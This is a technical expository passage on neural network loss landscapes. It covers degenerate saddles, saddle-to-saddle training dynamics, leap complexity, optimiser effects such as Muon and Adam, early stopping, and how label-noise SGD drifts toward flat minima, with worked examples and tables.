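A second theorem shows that at any critical point other than a global minimum, some tensor uses fewer dimensions of a bond than are available. If the bond has dimension 1, this means that a weight is zero, as at every saddle of the abcx network. Furman and colleagues used AI models to write formal proofs of both theorems and checked them with the proof assistant Lean.

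The proof of the first theorem also constructs a path from each minimum-norm saddle along which the loss falls. The path involves a group of N nodes connected by underused bonds, with no underused bonds leading out of the group. It changes all N tensors at once by an amount t along the unused directions. If only some of them change, the output stays the same, because each unused direction meets a neighbouring tensor that is still zero along it. The output therefore changes in proportion to tᴺ, and for a suitable choice of directions the loss falls in proportion to tᴺ too, so the path is flatter when more nodes have to change together. At the origin of the abcx network N is 3, which gives the cubic term found earlier.

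### What the theorem assumes

The theorem also requires that the network can represent the target exactly, that the loss is squared error averaged over all possible inputs, and that the network has no cycles. Furman and colleagues show by counterexample that the minimum-norm condition cannot simply be dropped. Their network has learned two of the target's three components. Its central tensor has six nonzero entries that do not affect the output because they are multiplied by weights that are zero. Adding the missing component requires increasing those weights, and the six entries then produce errors in direct proportion to the increase. The useful component grows at most as the cube of the change, so small changes raise the loss, and the point is a bad local minimum. Its squared weights sum to 14, while 8 would be enough for the same output.

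Without the minimum-norm condition, a weaker result still holds. From any point with positive loss, some continuous path leads to a lower loss without the loss increasing along the way. The path may first have to cross a long flat stretch, so this result does not rule out bad local minima, where gradient descent would stay put because the gradient is zero.

The other assumptions matter too. If the network cannot represent the target, even fitting a product of three vectors to a general three-way array can have bad local minima. Losses other than squared error can create spurious critical points in linear networks with a narrow hidden layer. Networks arranged in a ring can have bad local minima even when they are heavily overparameterised. Ordinary neural networks do not satisfy the assumptions, because they use each input many times and have nonlinear activations.

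### The parity saddle in numbers

Furman and colleagues use a binary tree with n − 1 nodes to compute the parity of all n input bits, where n is a power of two and at least 4. The solution has an XOR gate at every node. They examine the point where every entry of every tensor is ½. At this point, the network ignores its input and assigns ½ to each answer.

This point is a saddle of order at least n/2. The loss can fall only if the output becomes correlated with parity. The correlation stays at zero if any leaf keeps all its entries at ½, because that leaf then passes on no information about its two bits. It also stays at zero if the root does not change. All n/2 leaves and the root must therefore change together, so the first term that can lower the loss is a product of at least n/2 + 1 small changes. Within a small distance r, the loss falls by at most Crⁿᐟ²⁺¹ for some constant C.

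A straight line from the saddle to the solution gives a limit in the other direction. An XOR tensor is the sum of a constant part, with every entry ½, and a sign part, with entries of ½ and −½. The saddle has only the constant parts. Adding s times the sign part at every node changes the loss from its value at the saddle by the factor

(1 − sⁿ⁻¹)²,

which is exactly how the loss of a chain of n − 1 equal weights behaves. The order is therefore at most n − 2. For n = 4 the two limits meet, so the order is exactly 2. Furman and colleagues conjecture that it is always n − 2, and checked this numerically for n = 4 and n = 8.

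Gradient flow that starts on this line stays on it and follows ds/dt ≈ sⁿ⁻²/8 for small s. The escape times below come from this equation.

| Inputs n | Largest possible fall in loss at distance 0.1, if C = 1 | Share of the loss removed at s = 0.1 | Escape time from s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 80 |
| 8 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 160,000 |
| 16 | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹² |
| 32 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10²⁸ |

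The constant C is unknown and may depend on n, so the second column shows only how the bound scales. With 32 inputs, the network can move a tenth of the way to the solution while the loss changes by far less than double-precision arithmetic can resolve.

The saddle is provably flat, but the idea that this flatness helps make parity hard to learn is a conjecture. No theorem shows that training from a typical start comes close to this saddle. Kearns's hardness result also concerns a family of functions, where the learner does not know which bits count, while the saddle belongs to a single known function. His result applies to any model that can represent parities, whatever its loss landscape.

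Noise complicates the conjecture further. To leave a local minimum, noisy gradient descent must climb a barrier, and the expected time grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the noise level. A saddle has no barrier, so noise can carry the weights across the flat region. Furman and colleagues therefore write that with noise, high-order degeneracy "may be necessary but not sufficient" for training to be difficult. Training may be difficult only if random motion is also unlikely to find the way out.

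### Shallow ReLU networks escape quickly

Networks with one hidden layer largely avoid this problem, even when their activation has a kink. In *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025) study activations that are linear on each side of zero, with different slopes. The loss has no gradient at some weights, so they call a point stationary if the loss does not fall to first order in any direction. This includes the bottom of a V-shaped valley but not the top of an upside-down V.

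Their criterion for escape is based on individual hidden units. In a network with one output, an escape neuron is a hidden unit with zero output weight whose input weights can turn so that its activity correlates with the errors. A stationary point with no escape neuron is a local minimum. With one output, it is also true that no local minimum has an escape neuron, and at any stationary point that has one, the loss falls along some direction in proportion to the square of the distance. Saddles in these networks therefore behave like strict saddles, and all have order 1.

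The ReLU network with output b·max(0, ax) shows both cases. At a = b = 0, increasing both weights to s lowers the loss by about s². If a is negative, the unit is inactive on the training example x = 1 and cannot be an escape neuron, which agrees with the region of bad minima found earlier.

Wu and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU units on five examples, with starting weights of about 0.000005 and a step size of 0.001. The loss left its first plateau at about step 42,000 and its second at about step 152,000, and the network then settled at a local minimum. The first escape took about 42 time units (42,000 steps of 0.001). Since ln(1/0.000005) is about 12, that time fits exponential growth at a rate of roughly 12/42, or 0.3. If the escape had taken 1/ε time units, as in the chain of three weights, it would have needed about 200 million steps.

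During each escape, units with very small weights grew. Gradient flow keeps the difference between a unit's squared input weights and its squared output weight constant, so a unit that starts near zero can have a tiny output weight only while its input weights are tiny too. Wu and colleagues prove that with one output and vanishingly small initial weights, gradient flow can approach only saddles where at least one unit's weights are all zero. This rules out escaping by separating two units that have grown in the same direction, as networks with smooth activations can do. Splitting a unit into copies with positive shares also keeps any local minimum without escape neurons a local minimum, so adding width this way does not make escape possible.

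The fast escape depends on having only one hidden layer. With positive weights and a positive input, a chain of ReLU units computes the same product as a linear chain, so a ReLU chain with three or four weights has the escape times calculated above.

### Predictive coding makes some saddles strict

Predictive coding, an alternative training method inspired by theories of the brain, can remove the degeneracy without changing the function the network computes. It treats the activity of every hidden layer as a separate variable. With the input and desired output fixed, it adjusts these activities to minimise an energy, which is half the sum of the squared differences between each layer's activity and the value predicted from the layer before. It then takes a gradient step on the weights.

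Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, derives the landscape that the weights move on in a linear network. Once the activities have settled, the energy is the squared error rescaled by a factor that depends on the weights. For the abcx network it is

F = ½(abc − 1)² / (1 + c² + b²c²).

Near the origin, F is about ½ − ½c², so the Hessian now has an eigenvalue of −1 and the saddle is strict. Increasing c alone lowers the energy, although the output stays at zero. Once c is large enough, a and b grow exponentially as well. When all three weights start at 0.01, gradient flow on F brings the output to half its target in about 11 time units, compared with 99 on the ordinary loss. The rescaling also flattens the minima. At (1, 1, 1), the denominator is 3, which reduces the only positive curvature from 3 to 1.

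Innocenti proves that the origin is a strict saddle of this energy for linear networks of any depth. The same is true of all critical points where the last weight matrix and the product of the others are both zero. Many of these points are non-strict saddles of the ordinary loss.

The experiments extend this to nonlinear networks. Innocenti and colleagues trained five-layer fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a data set of clothing images, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All the networks started close to the origin, at a scale of 0.005, and the learning rate was 0.001 for both predictive coding and ordinary training on the loss. Predictive coding left the origin much sooner with linear, tanh and ReLU activations. They also trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 units to fit a matrix of rank 3. Ordinary gradient descent slowed down at three saddles in turn,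 while predictive coding quickly escaped each one when started nearby. Some of these saddles are not covered by the theorems, and they conjecture that every saddle of the energy is strict.

The comparisons count weight updates rather than computing time. Predictive coding must let the activities settle before each update, and Innocenti and colleagues report that this takes much longer in deeper networks, where the saddles of the ordinary loss are also flattest. The starting points were deliberately close to the origin, so the experiments do not measure how much time predictive coding would save from a standard initialisation.

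## Training that moves from one saddle to the next

When training starts from small weights, the loss often stays almost level for a long time, drops suddenly, and then levels off again. During each plateau the weights may be passing close to a saddle, and researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The network usually computes a simpler function at each saddle than at the next, which offers one explanation for simplicity bias over time, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complex ones.

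### Two singular values, learned in turn

The clearest case is a linear network with one hidden layer. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives exact formulas for this network's learning dynamics, assuming that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The matrix Σ of correlations between inputs and outputs then contains everything the network can learn from the data. The singular value decomposition splits Σ into modes. Each mode links one direction in input space to one direction in output space, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link.

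If each mode starts with its own direction among the hidden units, the modes never interact. Each one then behaves like an abx network with target s:

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

When a = b, the product u = ab follows du/dt = 2u(s − u). Starting from u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀).

This is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at about time ln(s/u₀)/(2s), so the network learns strong modes before weak ones.

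The earlier linear network with targets 2x₁ and x₂ has singular values 2 and 1. Suppose all the active weights start at 0.001, so that both products start at 10⁻⁶.

| Time | Mode with s = 2 | Mode with s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.00005 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.0004 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.003 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
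| 7 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.005 |

Around time 5, the outputs are close to 2x₁ and 0, and the weights pass near the surface of strict saddles found earlier for this network, where the loss is ½.

Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus but not the drops. A mode takes 2.2/s time units to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength, however small it was at the start. With products starting at 10⁻¹², the two modes are half learned at times 7.1 and 13.8, instead of 3.6 and 6.9. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives this result in the limit of small starting weights. If the modes start at a size of order ρ and time is measured in units of ln(1/ρ), a mode with singular value s switches on at time 1/(2s). Between switches, the network is at a saddle of the loss, where it computes exactly the modes that are already on.

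The formula still works well with random starting weights, even though they do not keep the modes separate. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 orthogonal inputs, and its learning curves stayed close to the formula's predictions. They found that a tanh network behaved similarly on the same task, but expected the similarity to depend on the task.

### Manifolds on which a wide network acts like a narrow one

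Most networks do not split into independent modes. Zhang and colleagues explain the same pattern more generally using invariant manifolds, which are sets of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves. As before, φ is the function a unit computes and u its input weights.

| Condition on φ | Relation between the weights that gradient flow preserves |
|---|---|
| none | two units have equal weights |
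| zero for every input at some u₀ | one unit has input weights u₀ and zero output weights |
| scales in proportion to u | one unit's weights are a multiple of another's |
| linear in u | one unit's weights are a combination of the others' |

When one of these relations holds, a network with one fewer unit could compute the same function. Each further relation reduces the number of units needed by one more. The effective width is the number of units still needed.

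The linear case shows why gradient flow preserves the relations. Let unit i have input weights uᵢ and output weights vᵢ, and let E be the part of Σ that the network has not yet learned. Then

dvᵢ/dt = Euᵢ, duᵢ/dt = Eᵀvᵢ,

with the same E for every unit. If the weights of unit 2 are γ times those of unit 1, their rates of change are also γ times as large, so the relation continues to hold. Together the two units contribute (1 + γ²)v₁u₁ᵀ, which unit 1 could supply alone if its output weights were 1 + γ² times larger.

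At a saddle of effective width h, the weights satisfy several of these relations. A small, carefully chosen perturbation breaks exactly one of them and puts the weights on an invariant manifold of effective width h + 1. Gradient flow stays on this manifold and eventually approaches a critical point that a network of width h + 1 would also have. If h + 1 units are too few to fit the data, this point is typically another saddle of the wide network, and the process can repeat. In the example with singular values 2 and 1, the effective width goes from 0 at the origin to 1 on the surface of saddles and then to 2 at the perfect fit.

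This argument shows that such paths exist, but a random perturbation would break all the relations at once. Training follows the paths closely only if one new direction or unit grows much faster than the others.

### Separation caused by the data or by the starting weights

In linear networks, the data cause the difference in speed. Near the origin E is almost equal to Σ, so the part of each unit's weights that lies along a mode grows as e^(st). Suppose the weights start at a typical size ε and the two largest singular values are s₁ > s₂. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the strongest part reaches a size of about 1, everything else is still of order

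ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

For singular values 2 and 1 and ε = 0.001, this is √0.001, or about 0.03. The weights of all the units now lie along the same mode, so the weight matrices are nearly rank one. Near the next saddle, E contains only the modes not yet learned, and the strongest of these dominates in the same way. Each transition increases the rank by one, or by more if several singular values are equal.

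In other networks, small differences between the starting weights have the same effect. We can see this by adding the outputs of two copies of a small network. The weights all start at 0.01 in the first copy and at 0.009 in the second, and the target is 1.

With two copies of abx, the weights in both copies grow at the same relative rate, so their ratio stays at 0.9. At the end of training, the copies supply 55% and 45% of the output. With two copies of abcx, the common weight w in each copy follows dw/dt = w²(1 − f), where f is the total output. So 1/w falls at the same speed in both copies, and the initial gap of 1/0.009 − 1/0.01 ≈ 11.1 never changes. When the weights in the first copy reach 1, those in the second are only 1/(1 + 11.1) ≈ 0.08. The second copy then supplies less than 0.1% of the output, although its weights started only 10% smaller.

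Linear attention works like the sum of abcx copies, because each head multiplies its value, key and query weights together. For such units, Zhang and colleagues derive that when one unit reaches a size of about 1, all the others are still of order ε. Each transition therefore adds one active unit, and the weights are sparse, with a few large units and the rest near zero. But in a linear network, every unit contributes to every mode, so the weights have low rank but are not sparse.

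Depth alone does not determine which kind of separation occurs. The units in one layer of a deep linear network share the weights of the other layers, so the output is still linear in each unit's input weights. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training increases the rank of such a layer rather than its number of active units, and their simulations support this. Their analysis of the dynamics covers only networks with one hidden layer or one attention layer, and part of it is heuristic. They leave open how close to an invariant manifold the weights must be for training to reach the next saddle before drifting away.

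### Which saddles training visits

Plain neuron splitting gives critical points for every activation, but none of the saddles Zhang and colleagues saw during training were of this type. Linear networks approached saddles where the units' weights were linear combinations of one another. ReLU networks approached saddles where the units' weights were proportional. On a plot of the input weights, all the units lay along one ray during the plateau and along two rays at the end. Linear attention and networks with quadratic activations approached saddles with idle units.

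The starting weights help explain why. Plain splitting produces two units with identical input weights, but random starting weights have different lengths. Early growth aligns their directions but not their lengths, so the weights become proportional rather than equal. Proportional weights are enough for an invariant manifold if the activation is linear or ReLU, but not if it is tanh, because tanh(2t) is not a multiple of tanh(t).

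Tanh networks that start from small weights first develop nearly rank-one weights, because tanh is almost linear near zero. Once the weights have grown, however, nothing keeps the network near a one-unit solution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. So although every tanh network has Fukumizu and Amari's lines of critical points, training does not necessarily come near them.

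Very small tanh networks may be an exception. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) study networks with two tanh units and attribute their plateaus to the origin and to the critical points that come from splitting a single unit. With only two units, the network can act like a narrower one mainly at these points.

### How many plateaus, and how long

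The two kinds of separation have different causes, so they should respond differently to changes in width and data. Zhang and colleagues tested this on tasks with three modes whose strengths were proportional to 1, 2^(−κ) and 3^(−κ). A larger κ makes the strengths more unequal.

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| more units or heads | almost no effect | shorter plateaus |
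| more nearly equal modes | shorter plateaus | shorter plateaus |
| exactly equal modes (κ = 0) | only the first plateau remains | several plateaus remain |

The results match the theory. Extra units in a linear network grow along the same modes at the same speeds, so they make little difference. Each extra attention head adds another random draw of starting weights. With more draws, the gaps between the heads with the largest starting weights are smaller, so the next head takes over sooner.

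The switching times 1/(2s) given earlier show how the data affect a linear network. If the three strengths add up to 1, the modes switch on at times 0.92, 1.83 and 2.75 for κ = 1, in units of ln(1/ρ). For κ = 0, all three switch on at 1.5, so the network goes straight from rank zero to rank three without visiting the saddles in between.

The theory also predicts that plateaus can occur when training does not start near a saddle, but only if it starts near an invariant manifold. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large, low-rank weights plus a small perturbation. The loss fell exponentially at first, then reached plateaus. There were no plateaus when the starting rank was already high enough to fit the data.

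In a test on real data, linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units were trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁶. The loss dropped twice. A different singular value of the first weight matrix grew at each drop, and the third stayed near zero. The second plateau was longer for digits that are harder to distinguish. In the linear network, the length of this plateau depends on a singular value of the data, which was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 and 1.38 for 3 and 5. The second mode therefore grew almost three times more slowly for the harder pair.

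Zhang and colleagues shortened the time a four-layer network spent near the saddle at the origin by adding a skip connection, which carries a signal past one or more layers unchanged. Training was fastest when the connection skipped two layers. The skipped layers could keep their weights near zero while the other two learned, so the network escaped the saddle as quickly as a two-layer network. Long delays near the origin may therefore matter less in deep networks with skip connections, such as transformers.

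### ReLU networks: a proof for special data

Zhang and colleagues note that mathematicians had proved the whole sequence of saddles only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own separate chain of weights. Town, Lewis and colleagues extend such a proof to ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026). They assume that the n training inputs are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and they take the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero.

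In this limit, training stays at one saddle for a while, then jumps to another as a single unit goes from zero to its final size. The unit then fits every example on which it is active and stops moving. A simple calculation gives the order of the units and the times of the jumps without training the network. If the starting size is α and we measure time in units of ln(1/α), a unit that has not yet grown moves towards full size at the rate

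(1/n)·√(Σ yᵢ²),

where the sum runs over the examples that the unit can still help to fit. These are the examples on which it is active, whose targets have the same sign as its output weight, and which no other unit has fitted.

Suppose four examples all have target 1, and two units have positive output weights. Unit A is active on examples 1, 2 and 3, and unit B on examples 3 and 4. A moves at a rate of √3/4 and reaches full size at time 2.31. B moves at a rate of √2/4, so it is 82% of the way there by then. Example 3 is now fitted, which slows B to a rate of ¼, and it reaches full size at time 3.04. The loss, averaged over examples, falls from ½ to ⅛ at the first jump, when A reaches full size, and to zero at the second, when B does.

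Town and colleagues compared the calculation with actual training of six units on 64 examples, and the loss dropped at the predicted times. The calculation is simple because it assumes the inputs are perpendicular, so fitting one example never disturbs another. Inputs in ordinary data are not perpendicular.

### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

For deep ReLU networks, the theory covers only the escape from the origin. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, cannot use Hessian eigenvectors there, because the saddle is non-strict and the ReLU kink makes the loss non-smooth. Instead they keep only the leading part of the loss, L₀, which for L layers of weights is multiplied by cᴸ when all the weights are multiplied by c. An escape direction is a vector ρ with squared length L at which

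∇L₀(ρ) = −sρ, with s > 0.

Gradient flow that starts along an escape direction ρ moves straight outward, and s is the escape speed. In the abcx network, L₀ = −abc, and (1, 1, 1) and the vectors made by reversing two of its signs are escape directions with speed 1. When the starting weights are small, their direction settles before they have grown much, and then they grow rapidly.

Their main theorem concerns the fastest escape direction. Deep in the network, each weight matrix is close to rank one, and the largest singular value of the matrix in layer ℓ exceeds the others by a factor that grows as ℓ^(1/4). The ReLU units there also have almost no nonlinear effect. More precisely, the share of the squared singular values that does not belong to the largest is at most

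8c/(√ℓ − c),

where c depends on the data and the escape speed. A share can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ℓ is greater than 81c². If c is 1, that means from layer 82 onwards.

Experiments show the low-rank pattern much earlier. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST from small weights. After it left the first saddle, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training, which suggests that the rank also rises at later saddles.

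The first few layers can behave differently. Bantzis and colleagues give an example with eight points spaced evenly around a circle, whose targets alternate between 1 and −1. In a three-layer network, the fastest escape direction with rank-one weights has speed √2 − 1, or about 0.414. A direction whose first weight matrix has rank two has speed 0.5, and training usually found it in wide networks. They conjecture that information passes through a bottleneck with more dimensions at each later saddle, but their proofs cover only the first escape.

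### Leap complexity

The number of units or the rank is only one measure of simplicity. Another depends on how many input variables a network must discover at the same time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, study targets that depend on only a few of d random inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. Two of their examples are

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄.

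The longer function is easier to learn because the network can find z₁ from the first term alone, and each later term then adds only one new variable. The shorter function is a parity, which gives no signal until the network has begun to combine all four variables.

The leap complexity of such a target is the largest number of new variables that any one term introduces when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the longer function and 4 for the parity. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that stochastic gradient descent, with a new example at every step, needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = 100 inputs this gives 100 steps for the longer function and a million for the parity.

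Each leap corresponds to a plateau, during which the network finds the next group of variables. In one experiment, a network with 100 inputs and 300 hidden units was trained on a target whose four terms had 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. Each term contained all the variables of the previous one, so the terms added 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables. The error fell in stages as the network learned each term in turn.

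Adding a term to a target can therefore make it much faster to learn, even though the formula becomes more complex. Under the conjecture, a product of eight variables takes about d⁷ steps to learn, and adding the product of the first four reduces this to about d³. The proof covers only Gaussian inputs, networks with one hidden layer, and training that adjusts the two layers of weights separately. It establishes the sequence of saddles only when the leaps get larger as training proceeds.

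### When the steps disappear

Large random starting weights are far from every invariant manifold of low effective width, so the plateaus disappear. In the example with singular values 2 and 1, if both products start at 0.1 instead of 10⁻⁶, the modes are half learned at times 0.7 and 1.1, and the two drops in loss merge into one. Zhang and colleagues found that plateaus shorten gradually as the starting weights get larger. At intermediate scales, their networks still learned roughly in order of complexity.

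With very large starting weights, a wide network behaves almost like a linear model in its weights, a regime often called lazy training. The loss then falls smoothly and training visits no saddles, but the network still learns some components of the target faster than others. Learning simple functions first is therefore not evidence that a network visited any saddles.

Some networks have no intermediate saddles. A linear network with a single output can compute any linear function with one hidden unit, so it needs no more units after training escapes the saddle at the origin.

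Whether training moves from saddle to saddle also depends on the optimiser. Muon, a recent optimiser for large models, builds on spectral descent, which makes all the singular values of the gradient matrix equal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) explains that in a linear network, spectral descent does not pass through the saddles and learns all the modes together. In the example above, the weights in both modes would grow at speed 1, so each product would grow as t². The weak mode would be complete at time 1 and the strong one at time 1.4, the reverse of the usual order.

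*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that the noise from small batches restores sequential learning in Muon. Muon equalises the singular values of the noisy gradient. When the true gradient is small compared with the noise, the average step is roughly proportional to the true gradient, so strong modes again grow faster than weak ones, as they do under gradient flow. The paper derives this for deep linear models.

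### From simpler first to better generalisation

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics determine the order in which a network learns. This order affects generalisation only if it changes the function the network computes at the end of training. In a linear network with enough units and enough varied data, only one function minimises the training loss, so training to the end gives that function regardless of the order in which the modes appear.

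Early stopping is one reason the order matters. The mode with singular value 1 in the table of times and losses could be a real pattern or an accident of noise in the training data. The network follows the same path in both cases, because the training data are the same.

| Stopping time | Training loss | Error if the weak mode is real | Error if it is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.0003 |
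| 8 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.40 |

Stopping at the saddle gives almost perfect generalisation if the simple function is the true one, and poor generalisation if it is not. The training loss does not distinguish the two cases, so choosing when to stop requires separate test data.

*An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) analyses this effect in linear networks with many modes. The network first learns the strong modes, which mostly reflect real structure, and both training and test error fall in stages. It then begins to learn modes that are mainly noise, and test error rises while training error keeps falling. Nonlinear networks went through the same stages but began to overfit earlier, because they learned some of the noise along with the strong modes.

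Maleknia and Sato prove that a network cannot settle at the true function when the data are noisy. At weights that compute the true function, the errors are exactly the noise, and the gradient is a sum of output derivatives weighted by these errors. This sum is nonzero for almost every draw of the noise, so the point is not critical. Maleknia and Sato conjecture that training typically passes a plateau and then a nearly optimal region, both shaped by saddles, before it settles at an overfitted solution.

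The order can also matter without early stopping if the data allow many perfect fits. Suppose a linear network must learn a 2 × 2 matrix, and the data specify that three entries are 1 but leave the bottom-right entry open, so any value there gives zero training loss. From very small starting weights, the network first becomes nearly rank one, and it can fit the three known entries while staying that way. The only rank-one matrix that fits them has 1 in the open entry, so the network predicts 1. This bias toward low rank gives the right answer if the true matrix has rank one, but the wrong answer if it has rank two, as it does when the open entry is 0.

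Town and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks. When training ends with a perfect fit, the sum of squared weights is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. The solution is simple in this sense, but the result does not bound the error on new data.

Small starting weights can also reduce error on new data. Weights from input directions that never vary in the training data receive no gradient, so they keep their starting values and add error when new data vary in those directions. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) concludes that large starting weights harm generalisation in deep linear networks when data are limited, and that early stopping remains effective as depth increases.

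A simple function can also fit the training data well by relying on the wrong features. Zhang and colleagues cite the finding that convolutional networks often classify objects by texture, although shape would generalise better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a more complex rule is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the extra length needed to describe the rule. More data can then improve generalisation by revealing that a simple shortcut sometimes fails. But when the complex patterns are unreliable, less data can help by keeping the network from learning them.

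## How gradient noise selects among equally good minima

On a manifold of minima, the gradient is zero, so gradient flow stops at the first point it reaches. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can keep moving if its steps stay noisy there. The noise averages to zero, but over many steps it can still produce a steady drift along the manifold.

Ordinary batch noise often cannot select among equally good minima, because once a network fits every training example perfectly, every batch has zero gradient and SGD stops. Theorists therefore usually study label noise, which adds a fresh random error to the target at every step. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, point out that this is the same as ordinary SGD on data that contain each example twice, once with its target raised and once with it lowered.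 No network can fit both copies, so the noise persists. They hope to show that ordinary SGD behaves similarly on any data that are hard enough to fit.

### The drift along ab = 1

In the abx network, let x = 1 and let the target be 1 + ε, where ε is σ or −σ with equal probability at each step. One step of SGD changes a to a − gb and b to b − ga, where g = η(ab − 1 − ε). Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

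new a² − new b² = (1 − g²)(a² − b²).

Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant because g² is negligible when the steps are tiny. With label noise, g is about ±ησ even on the hyperbola of minima, so each step shrinks a² − b² by a fraction of about η²σ². After k steps, a² − b² is about e^(−η²σ²k) times its starting value. As it tends to zero, the parameters move toward (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the only points on the hyperbola where a² = b².

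The table follows the drift from (2, ½) with η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, leaving out the small fluctuations around the hyperbola.

| Steps | a | b | a² − b² | Hessian trace, a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| 40,000 | 1.38 | 0.72 | 1.38 | 2.43 |
| 80,000 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 2.06 |
| 160,000 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 2.00 |

At the starting point, a displacement off the hyperbola decays by a factor of e in about 24 steps, while a² − b² takes 40,000 steps to decay by the same factor. All points on the hyperbola compute the same function, so the drift along it has no effect on generalisation here. The drift does reduce the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues.

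### Why the trace falls

When a network is trained on squared error with label noise, its weights fluctuate equally in every curved direction around a perfect fit. The Hessian there is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples, where f is the network's output. Each step adds noise ηε∇f, where η is the learning rate and ε is the label noise, with variance σ². In a direction with curvature h, this noise has variance η²σ²h. The gradient shrinks any displacement in that direction by a fraction ηh per step, which reduces the variance of the displacement by a fraction of about 2ηh. The two effects balance when that variance is η²σ²h/(2ηh) = ησ²/2, which doesn't depend on h.

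These fluctuations raise the average loss to ½ · (ησ²/2) · tr H, where tr H is the trace. The weights can lower this average by moving to where the valley is wider. Nothing pulls them back along the manifold, so the small pushes add up. Each step moves the weights by an average of

−(η²σ²/4) ∇ tr H,

where ∇ includes only directions along the manifold. On ab = 1 this gives the same rate as the direct calculation.

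Blanc and colleagues identified this effect but proved it only locally, for movements of size about η^0.4 over η^(−1.6) steps. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, followed the drift much further, to points where the loss plus a penalty on curvature is nearly stationary. They also found that the penalty changes at larger step sizes. Each eigenvalue h then contributes

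−(1/2η) ln(1 − ηh/2) = h/4 + ηh²/16 + …,

which grows without limit as h approaches 2/η, so large eigenvalues count for more than they do in the trace. In the abx network with η = 0.01, this speeds up the drift by 2% at (2, ½) and doubles it at (10, 0.1). Averaging over a batch of B examples weakens the drift by a factor of B, and the usual amount of momentum makes the penalty ten times stronger.

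*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes the complete motion over about η⁻² steps, in the limit of small learning rate η and for any type of noise. It assumes that the loss is Morse–Bott along the minima. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the weights wander randomly along the manifold and drift toward a smaller product of the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian. On the curve ab = 1 there is only one nonzero eigenvalue, so this drift also points toward (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

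The trace appears because the covariance of label noise is proportional to the Hessian. For SGD noise, *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) reports that the covariance grows more than proportionally with curvature, which would make the noise in nearly flat directions weaker still. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which ordinary batch noise drives the weights around a cycle forever, so batch noise need not minimise any fixed quantity. The penalty also depends on the optimiser. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) derives a different one for Adam, which uses a separate step size for each weight, and finds that under label noise this penalty is closer to those that favour sparse weights.

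### When the drift changes the function

In other models, the minima on a manifold compute different functions, which agree on the training data but not elsewhere. Li and colleagues study a model with output Σ wⱼxⱼ, where each coefficient is wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ² and training adjusts the u's and v's. If every input is 1 or −1, the trace on the manifold of minima is

4 Σ (uⱼ² + vⱼ²).

For a given wⱼ, the smallest possible value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² is |wⱼ|, reached when uⱼ or vⱼ is zero. The drift therefore favours functions with a small Σ|wⱼ|. Statisticians have long used the same sum as a penalty to find sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero.

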